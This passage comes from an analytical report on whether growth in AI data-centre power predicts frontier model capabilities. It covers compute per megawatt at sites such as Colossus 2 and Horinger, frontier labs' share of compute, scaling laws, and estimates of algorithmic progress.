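The agreement on 40% is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI's compute estimates already include its figures for chip efficiency. Both trends also rest on few data points. The power trend has six, two of which are New Carlisle breaking its own record. When the researchers varied the sizes and dates within their margins of error, growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year for power and from 2.3 to 5.1 for computing. The estimate of computing per megawatt also depends on which sites are compared. It nearly doubled each year between Papillion, which held the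 records for both power and computing in August 2024, and Colossus 2, which held both in June 2026.

xAI's two sites make a cleaner pair because the company has disclosed their chips. Between February 2025 and June 2026, computing per megawatt at its newest site rose from 720 to 1,180 H100-equivalents, or about 45% a year. But nearly all of the gain came in one step, when xAI moved from H100-generation chips to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Colossus 2 already had about 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt when its first cluster started up in October 2025. Over the next eight months its power quadrupled and its computing quadrupled with it.

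The 1.4 is therefore an average across the industry and over several years. For a single developer over a few months, computing may grow exactly as fast as power, or a change of chips may increase computing by 60% with no extra power. Applying the yearly average to Colossus 2's expansion would have overstated its computing.

The power and computing records could also diverge over the next two years. Epoch AI finds that the three sites due to set power records in 2028 have only about half the power that the trend predicts. A line fitted to the planned sites grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, compared with 2.3 for the trend. But in June 2026 Epoch AI forecast that the computing record would be back on trend by early 2028, helped by Meta's Hyperion site. Hyperion would then have 3.7 million H100-equivalents on about 1,680 MW, nearly twice as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. If both forecasts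 are right, people who follow only power will see a slowdown that hasn't happened in computing. Both forecasts depend on construction dates and on chips not yet installed, and Epoch AI treats the planned sites as weak evidence of a slowdown.

### OpenAI's three years of figures

Records for single sites are a poor guide to a whole company, because a company can use many sites. OpenAI has disclosed the total power of the data centres it was renting at the end of each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures into computing, using Nvidia's chip specifications and assumptions about which chip generations OpenAI was using.

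| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 670 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | 890 |

Power roughly tripled each year and computing roughly quadrupled, which implies that computing per megawatt rose by about a third a year. That estimate depends largely on the assumed mix of chips.

The levels are less certain than the growth rate. OpenAI did not specify whether its gigawatts include cooling. Epoch AI assumes they exclude it, as is usual in the industry. If they include it, the compute estimates should be up to 30% lower, but the growth rate would be unaffected as long as OpenAI used the same definition every year. Rounding affects the first year more than later ones, because its figure of 0.2 gigawatts could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25. With rounding, growth in 2024 may have been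 as low as 2.2 times or as high as 4.3.

OpenAI's cloud spending provides one partly independent check. Media reports put it at $16 billion in 2025, and dividing that by plausible hourly chip prices gives a broadly similar amount of computing. Neither approach counts the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add about 25%, or 50% at most.

OpenAI forecasts internally that its capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, the example Epoch AI uses, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025. If computing per watt also grows 1.4-fold a year, total computing would grow about 3.5-fold a year, slightly slower than it has so far.

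### When electricity use stood still

Power has been a usable guide to AI computing only because computing has grown much faster than efficiency. In the 2010s, electricity use would have been a very bad guide to data-centre activity. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that worldwide consumption by data centres rose only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh, while the number of compute instances, roughly the separate workloads that servers run, grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

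Processors did more computing per watt and used less power when idle. Virtualisation let one physical server do the work of several, so companies needed fewer half-idle machines. Many companies also moved from their own server rooms to large cloud data centres with much lower cooling overheads.

Data-centre electricity use levelled off in the 2010s because efficiency gains almost exactly offset growth in demand. Demand grew by only about 26% a year from 2010 to 2018, while energy per instance fell by about 20% a year, so each kilowatt-hour supported about 25% more work than the year before. AI chips are improving faster, by 40% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. At that rate of chip improvement, the growth of AI computing would have to slow to about 40% a year before its power use stopped rising.

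The comparison is rough because an instance is not a fixed number of FLOP. Some of the earlier savings are also hard to repeat. At a site with a peak PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads take only a sixth of the power, so removing them would save at most that much. Still, the 2010s show that computing can grow while electricity use stays flat. If AI investment slowed sharply, power demand could level off while computing kept growing by tens of per cent a year.

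### Horinger, where power buys less

A site in China shows the opposite, with much more power than its computing would suggest. Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, is building a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power from 18 August 2026. On that date Colossus 2 had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 MW. Horinger therefore had 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its computing, or about 40% as much computing per megawatt. At 40% utilisation, the 10^27 FLOP run would take 26 days at Colossus 2 and almost exactly a year at Horinger.

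The chips explain the gap. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch AI's research, reports that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. By Huawei's own figures, a 910C is equivalent to 76% of an H100. Xataka also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, very close to the ratio between the two sites.

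Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the time between sale and installation. They estimated the buildings' power at 286 MW and compared this with the figures for the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Their estimate covers four buildings, three of which were operating. Any of these numbers could be off by tens of per cent, but only a much larger error would remove a 2.5-fold gap.

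Horinger also illustrates a simpler problem, which is unused racks. Only about 76% of the racks in the area are in use, according to local reports, so the researchers multiply each building's capacity by 76%. Without that correction, an estimate based on the number of rooftop fans would overstate the power of the installed equipment by nearly a third. American sites that haven't reported an occupancy rate may have the same problem, although the scarcity of chips gives their operators a strong reason to fill the racks.

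Efficiency at Horinger may even fall. Another building, due in early 2028, would raise the site's power from 216 to 351 MW (63%) but its computing by only 36%. Epoch AI expects the building to use Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists that chip at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the H100's speed. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, up to 15,488 in one system, which uses more electricity.

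Power figures from different countries should be corrected for chip efficiency before they are added together. If China added 10 GW of data centres with Huawei chips and the United States added 10 GW with Nvidia's latest chips, the two would look equal on a chart of power, but the American sites would have about 2.5 times the computing capacity.

### How much of the computing is frontier AI

The second premise is about who uses the computing. Epoch AI (May 2026) estimated how much computing the five best-resourced developers had at the end of 2025 and compared it with the world total. The evidence for these estimates differs a lot between companies.

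| Developer | Estimated computing, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | Disclosed power, reported spending |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | A rival's memo, one large known site |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Disclosures about the Colossus sites |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million or so in operation | Google's statements about its cloud business |
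| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million at most | Third-party estimates |

The world total of running AI chips is uncertain because chips take time to install. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together then had between 20% and 30% of the total. The Google and Meta laboratories add roughly 15%, and chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add up to 5% more.

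The sum is between 35% and 50%, so "under half" is likely but not certain. Epoch AI calls the estimates more tentative than its usual data. The figures for Google and Meta are largely guesses about how each company divides its own chips. Microsoft and Amazon also develop large models, and including them would raise the share. However, the estimate includes all the work of the laboratories it covers, even on older and smaller models, which inflates frontier AI's share.

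The rest probably goes to less advanced language models, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and systems for images, biology or robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, also use a lot of computing. Third-party estimates suggest that Meta split its AI chips about equally between recommender systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. Chips used for recommender systems can draw as much power as any others, but they do not help build better language models.

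Figures on who owns AI computing cannot replace information about who uses it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from such companies, so the owners' share could rise whether the share used by frontier developers rises or falls.

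Power can also exaggerate how close two developers are. OpenAI's memo about Anthropic put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing to power, 1.4 GW would have given Anthropic about 1.06 million H100-equivalents, or 62% of OpenAI's computing. Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain part of the difference, but a competitor's memo isn't a neutral source.

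The indicator is less reliable because the share has been rising. With a constant share, even one below half, total power and frontier computing could grow in step, with the same correction for efficiency every year. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in 2025, compared with threefold for the world, so growth in total power understated OpenAI's growth. Anthropic's computing was probably growing even faster.

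OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep growing faster than the world's total computing for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% of that total and quadruple their computing every year while the total triples. Their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Soon after that, they can grow only as fast as the total, so their growth has to slow unless the industry builds faster. The same rise in the world's data-centre power may therefore stand for rapid growth in frontier computing in 2026 and much slower growth a few years later.

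### Training, experiments and inference

Even if one frontier developer used all of a site's chips, it would divide them among final training runs, experiments and inference. Experiments include small runs that test an idea and large ones that produce models the developer never releases.

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute between research, training and inference. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), a short analysis also from Epoch AI's researchers, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with around $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to inference. It attributed only a minority of the $5 billion to the final training runs of released models. The estimate is two years old, and OpenAI's products have far more users now, so inference may well take a larger share.

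Berkeley Lab's estimate that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 covers every AI server in the United States, including those of companies that only run models built by others. A frontier developer will naturally spend a larger share of its computing on research than the average user of AI chips does, so the estimate does not necessarily contradict the point above.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing capacity from the demand side. It adds up the demand from chatbots, video generation, surveillance and other services, and finds that they would need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Because inference chips are busy only about 55% of the time, the number needed rises to 431,000. Training adds 128,000, which is 23% of the combined total.

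The author then assumes that only 20% of all China's AI chips are working at any moment, with the others in reserve, in transit or not yet running, and estimates a total of 2.8 million. A colleague who counted chip shipments had found 2.7 million. This agreement is limited reassurance, because the 20% could plausibly be anything from 10% to 30%. The total would be about 5.6 million at 10% and about 1.9 million at 30%. The author acknowledges that much of this is guesswork.

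Training is also less distinct from inference than it used to be. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and then trains it on the attempts that went well. Producing those attempts uses the same kind of computation as answering customers.

Because developers can move chips between these jobs, power limits but does not determine the size of a training run. The 10^27 FLOP run needs about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, or 17% of the computing OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could have made the run several times larger without adding power by giving up experiments or serving fewer customers. It could also have added hundreds of megawatts for new customers and trained a smaller model. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's capacity had grown.

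Inference counts towards the second premise, which is only that the computing trains or runs the most capable models. It is much weaker evidence for the third premise, because running more copies of a model for customers doesn't make the next model better, except indirectly through the revenue that funds it.

### The Colossus sites

xAI has been better at building data centres than at turning them into leading models. Its contractors began to clear land beside an existing building for Colossus 2 on 28 February 2025, and the first cluster was running by October. By mid-June 2026, less than 16 months after the clearing began, the site had more computing than any other that Epoch AI tracked. Yet xAI's Grok models trail the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster who looked for the largest site and expected the best model to come from its owner would have picked the wrong company.

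Part of the explanation is that a company can have one very large site and still have less computing in total than a rival. At the end of 2025, xAI had less than half as much computing as OpenAI, whose computing was spread over many data centres. The other part is that xAI doesn't use all of its computing itself. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, also shares the Colossus sites with xAI to develop models.

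The agreement transferred computing to a competitor, in an amount equal to almost half of what xAI had at the end of 2025, without requiring any change to the buildings. The transfer would not appear in a record of power by site, and anyone using a record of power by owner would still attribute the computing to xAI.

The data behind Epoch AI's power record lists each site's current user, even in rows for earlier dates. Anthropic therefore appears as the user of Colossus 1 in every row, including those for 2024, when xAI was using the site itself. Anyone who adds up past power by user would overstate Anthropic's computing and understate xAI's for the period before the deal.

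For the industry as a whole, the rental supports the second premise. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company could afford to take over chips that were earning xAI less. If computing generally goes to the developers with the most successful models, total power may be a reasonable guide to frontier developers' resources even when a particular site's power is a poor guide to its owner's next model.

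## How far more computing explains better models

Anthropic could afford to rent Colossus 1 because its models were already selling well. Successful developers can buy more computing, so developers with good models would tend to use large data centres even if the extra computing did little to improve those models. The third premise, that more compute yields more capability, therefore needs evidence from cases where compute varied and everything else stayed much the same. Experiments on scaling laws come closest to providing that evidence.

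### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave a probability p to the token that really came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as models get bigger and train on more text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

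L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can be certain what the next word of a text will be. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and a finite amount of text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer needs more compute to shrink both errors.

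If the developer keeps N and D in balance, the formula reduces to one in compute, C, with R as a constant:

L = E + R/C^γ

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used an E of 1.9 and found a γ of 0.093 for small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. With these values, a model with a loss of 2.9 has a reducible loss of 1.0. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, so the total loss falls to 2.71. Another factor of ten lowers it to 2.55. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token, e^(−L), rises from 5.5% to 6.7% and then 7.8%.

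Halving the reducible loss at that rate would take about 1,700 times as much compute. With the γ of 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found on different data, it would take about 90 times as much. Returns are therefore steady but small, and their exact size depends on the data and on how the model splits text into tokens.

### From prediction error to useful ability

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with any particular task, so a fall from 2.9 to 2.7 doesn't show whether a model can fix a bug or check a contract.

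The same improvement in a model can also raise test scores by different amounts. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, when measured on the scale from which Epoch AI developed the ECI. A benchmark score instead follows the S-shaped curve of the ECI formula, so it hardly changes while the questions are far too hard or far too easy for the model.

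Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how training compute affects scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds (its score, corrected for guessing, divided by the gap between that corrected score and 100%) by about 2.2. That would raise a corrected score from 5% to 10%, from 50% to 69%, or from 95% to 98%. The same increase in compute can therefore produce a large gain on a benchmark or almost none, depending on the model's starting score.

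Scores on some tests don't improve with more compute at a given scale. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports results on eleven benchmarks for ten kinds of small model, trained with budgets of up to 10^20 FLOP. Scores on eight of the benchmarks rose clearly with compute. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, accuracy was still 50.8% at the largest budget, compared with 50% for guessing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell as compute rose.

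Model size also explains some skills better than others. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that size explained 81% of the variation in how many facts they knew, but only about half of the variation in their command of language.

Finally, scaling laws for loss describe only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's usefulness comes from post-training, which is everything a developer does after that stage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful without making its pre-training more efficient.

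### Effective compute and the pace of algorithmic progress

Effective compute measures better methods and more hardware on one scale. If new methods let a developer reach last year's capability with a third of the compute, a 10^26 FLOP run this year is equivalent to a 3 × 10^26 FLOP run last year. This improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. The three best-known estimates of its pace differ by a factor of up to 20.

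The lowest estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training. Over that period, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Several other estimates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, cites a guess of about 4 times from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 times based on the falling prices of open models. Mertens and her co-authors estimate that progress shared across the industry was 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year.

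Ho and colleagues arrived at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Their method has three steps.

1. Take three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and measure how much capability rises with the natural logarithm of compute. The average slope was 0.168.
2. Use that slope to subtract the contribution of compute from the capability of each frontier model. What remained rose by 0.297 a year.
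3. Convert this back into compute: e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

The wide range comes mainly from the slope. The Llama 2 family had a slope of 0.20, which implied a 4-fold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 had a slope of 0.12, which implied a gain of about 20-fold. A lower slope means that compute helps less, so better methods must account for more of the same progress.

The highest estimate, a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher took a series of scores on an index combining ten benchmarks and estimated how fast the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each score was falling. The median across scores was a factor of 16 a year, and an average using his own weights was 57.

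Leaving out one score would cut that weighted average from 57 to about 25. At that score, 45 points, six models released within seven months gave a rate of 30,000 times a year. Scher himself expects a lower rate than the headline figure, about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic who called the method unreliable still predicted that the compute needed for one level of capability would fall about 13-fold in a year.

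Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. Developers can't use distillation to reach a capability that no model has yet. The catch-up rate therefore helps estimate how soon others can copy a frontier model, but it probably overstates the effect of better methods on the frontier.

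Other differences are technical. The lower estimate leaves out post-training, where developers have made some of their largest recent gains. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy threshold makes algorithms look unimportant, because older methods could have reached it with a little more compute, while a hard threshold makes them seem to explain almost everything. Tuning models to the benchmarks also inflates recent gains.

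Even 3 times a year may be too high. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one critic has argued that the underlying study overstated the total gain since 2012 about tenfold, because compute and efficiency rose together in its data. That would leave about 2 times a year. A co-author of the study, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, has a higher best guess of 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

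### How much of the growth comes from power

These estimates make it possible to work out what part of the growth in effective compute is due to power. Suppose that frontier training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year. Effective compute then grows 15 times. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so that each factor gets a share:

share from compute = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59%

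If frontier training runs draw twice as much power each year, the power share is ln 2 / 2.71, or 26%. The compute share already includes this 26%.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Share from all compute | Share from power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% | 26% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% | 20% |
| 16 times | 80 times | 37% | 16% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 28% | 12% |

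The bottom two rows use catch-up rates, so the top two are better guides to the frontier. Using Epoch AI's measured growth in training power, 2.2 times a year, would raise the 26% to 29%.

When compute grows 5 times a year and power only doubles, the remaining factor of 2.5 must come from elsewhere. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper with Epoch AI, identifies three sources. The first is the 40% yearly gain in chip energy efficiency already mentioned. The second is longer training runs, which have grown by about 50% a year among frontier models since 2018. The third is a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would add about 15% a year if completed over five years. Together these give a factor of about 2.4 a year (1.4 × 1.5 × 1.15).

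Training duration, one of the three factors, has little room left to grow. Many frontier runs already last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer while their competitors release new models. EPRI expects durations to grow by only 10% to 20% a year until 2030. If compute kept growing at the same rate, power would have to rise faster and would account for a larger share of that growth.

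The table covers only the power used by individual training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI power was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, so most of a developer's electricity doesn't appear in the calculation. The 5 times figure is also a long-run rate. According to the Epoch AI article, capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In such a year, the compute share would be far below 59%.

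A more serious problem is that the calculation treats compute and algorithms as independent. Even if compute's share of progress is 26%, the other 74% would continue after power stopped growing only if better algorithms would still appear, and work as well, without more compute.

### Algorithms that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether better algorithms work equally well at every scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of small sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. Most of the other improvements they tested each raised efficiency by less than a factor of 2 at any scale.

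The researchers then extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated that methods had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Two changes accounted for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more at larger scales. A developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from better methods over the same period, less than from better hardware.

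The researchers estimated the gain by extrapolating to a scale about 100,000 times larger than that of their LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. They also took their estimate of the effect of better data from other people's work, and the Epoch AI article argues that data may account for much of recent progress. The experiment is good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but not that 88% of them do.

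*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capability equals algorithmic quality A times training compute T, but only while T is larger than A. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Progress would then eventually stop if compute stopped growing, however large a share of progress a logarithmic breakdown attributed to algorithms. The paper also offers a more optimistic explanation for the dependence on compute: researchers invented methods suited to large scale because they expected to have it, and might find other methods if compute were scarce.

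Compute may also be needed to discover better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments, E, and on how hard new ideas have become to find:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If algorithms improve 3× a year while compute grows 5× a year, λ/β would have to be 0.68. If compute growth then slowed to 2.2× a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress would slow to 1.7× a year and effective compute would grow 3.9× a year. If algorithmic progress did not depend on compute, effective compute would grow 6.7× a year.

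The equation leaves out researchers' ideas and labour, which surely count for something, and its authors call this assumption contestable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes the middle position that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, but more spending on algorithms would make up part of the loss. Power's contribution is therefore above the 20% to 26% in the table, but nobody has measured by how much.

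### What comparisons between models show

Whitfill and his co-authors also plotted time horizon against training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, estimating most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them. The Llama models all trained on the same text regardless of size, so the researchers also replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same loss, which raised the figure to 95%. This is the cleanest support for the third premise because the methods barely change within a family, but it consists of only 30 data points from two families, and the gains seem to level off slightly among the largest models.

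Compute explains much less when the methods differ. Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and fitted MMLU-Pro scores to training compute, release period and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and about 45% among 122 models from major developers. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

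The researchers attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last, the score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. The large share for compute at the frontier is compatible with the 32%, because these two models were about 5,000 times apart in compute and few pairs of models differ by that much.

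The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. The researchers used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, from a website that estimates undisclosed figures. EPRI's estimate is about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth as much. With EPRI's estimate and the same slope, compute would contribute 1.9 of the gain of 2.5. The slope was also lower among the larger models from major developers, 0.47 instead of 0.79. With that slope and EPRI's estimate, compute would account for a little under half of the gain. The researchers still found compute to be the largest factor when they repeated their analysis without the website's estimates, so its rank seems more reliable than its estimated share of the gain.

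Their sample also excludes reasoning models, which have led the frontier since late 2024. Adding the ten such models in their data made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly better, although it probably took less training compute. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The frontier normally takes about a year to gain that much. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute at their average slope, or between 16 and 106 times as much at the slopes of the individual Llama families.

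A forecast of OpenAI's next model based on the size of its training run would have got the direction of change wrong. The company's total computing was still a good guide, since it grew about fourfold that year. OpenAI spent much of its computing on experiments, which may have produced the methods that let it train GPT-5 with less computing. The Epoch AI article quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Finding out which ideas work at large scale takes large test runs, which don't count towards the finished model's training compute.

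Larger models may also have helped to train other models. The same article says there is some chance that o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and outsiders can't tell how much either model contributed to GPT-5.

A single pair of models is weak evidence. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. This gap mostly reflects differences in how the two companies work. If it were the result of one month's algorithmic progress, compute requirements would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year at that rate. OpenAI did improve its best model without a larger training run, but we can't tell from GPT-5 alone how long that could continue.

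### Reasoning training and longer inference

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning. The method can produce a large gain without a new round of pre-training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without it. Gundlach and his co-authors cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as 10 times more pre-training compute.

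These gains weaken the link between training compute and capability, but they don't remove the need for computing. A model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer uses more electricity on every question. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress in the training figures is therefore compute that has moved from training to inference. That compute would still show up in total power, but not in the power of the largest training run.

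Reasoning models also give developers an incentive to train more. OpenAI reports that performance keeps improving with more reinforcement learning. EPRI explains that a company that spends heavily on inference gains more from training a better model, because a better model needs fewer steps to reach the same answer. Using a simple model of this trade-off, Epoch AI's researchers calculated that it would be efficient for a developer to spend about equally on training and inference. However, EPRI acknowledges that reasoning models have made the future growth of training compute less certain.

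### DeepSeek and the rebound in use

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became the best-known example of building strong models with less compute. Its V3 model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about 10% of the training compute, and its reasoning model R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. In January 2025, many people concluded that the industry would need fewer chips and less electricity than planned.

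DeepSeek's final training runs don't include all the compute behind its results. When a model learns from data that a larger model produced, which is called distillation, researchers normally count only the smaller model's training. According to the Epoch AI article, DeepSeek's progress is easier to explain if it relied heavily on distillation. To the extent that it did, its efficiency depended on someone else having trained an expensive model first.

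Total use didn't fall either. After R1's release, every large American cloud company announced that it would invest substantially more in AI in 2025. Economists call this a rebound. When something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that total use of the inputs rises. Cheaper training makes more capable models affordable, and these may attract enough customers to justify larger training runs.

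The timing alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek's efficiency caused any of the spending, since the companies were already expanding fast. The longer record is more informative. EPRI notes that training efficiency improved about threefold a year over a decade in which training compute grew fourfold or more a year. Efficiency gains of the usual size didn't stop the growth, though nobody knows how much slower or faster it would have been without them. If capability stopped improving with scale, or customers stopped paying for the improvement, better methods would instead reduce the power developers need, after bringing them to that point sooner.

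EPRI estimates that DeepSeek-V3's training run needed only about 3 MW. The runs for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used up to about 150 MW. Satellite images can reveal a new site built for a 150 MW run, but a 3 MW run fits inside an ordinary data centre without noticeably changing the building's total demand.

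## Whether power growth comes before capability growth

A large training run needs a large data centre, and construction has to finish before training can start there. This is the main reason to expect power demand to grow before capabilities do, as the fourth premise requires. How much warning a forecaster gets depends on which stage of a data centre's life they can observe.

### From cleared land to a released model

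A site for frontier training usually goes through these stages:

1. Land, permits and power supply. The developer acquires land, applies for permits, and either signs a contract for grid power or installs its own generators. New transmission lines typically take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026).
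2. Construction. The same study gives one to two years for the fastest large sites and two to three for a typical data centre. xAI needed only 122 days for Colossus 1, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports.
3. Fitting out. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Chips take about half a year to arrive, but the developer can order them during construction.
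4. Training. Many frontier runs last more than 100 days.
5. Post-training, testing and release. Developers rarely disclose how long this takes.

Power growth can come before or after capability growth. OpenAI's Stargate project relies on gas turbines, and Epoch AI expects it to draw more on the grid later (*What you need to know about AI data centers*). Much of a site's grid power may therefore arrive after its first training run.

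Suppose a developer clears land in January 2025 and opens the site 18 months later. It trains a model there for 100 days, spends three months refining and testing it, and releases it in early January 2027. The table shows when an outsider would see each signal, assuming the IEA and Berkeley Lab publish as quickly as they did in 2026.

| Signal | Date | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land in satellite images | January 2025 | 2 years before |
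| First operation | July 2026 | 6 months before |
| IEA estimate of 2026 consumption | April 2027 | 3 months after |
| Berkeley Lab estimate of 2026 consumption | June 2028 | 17 months after |

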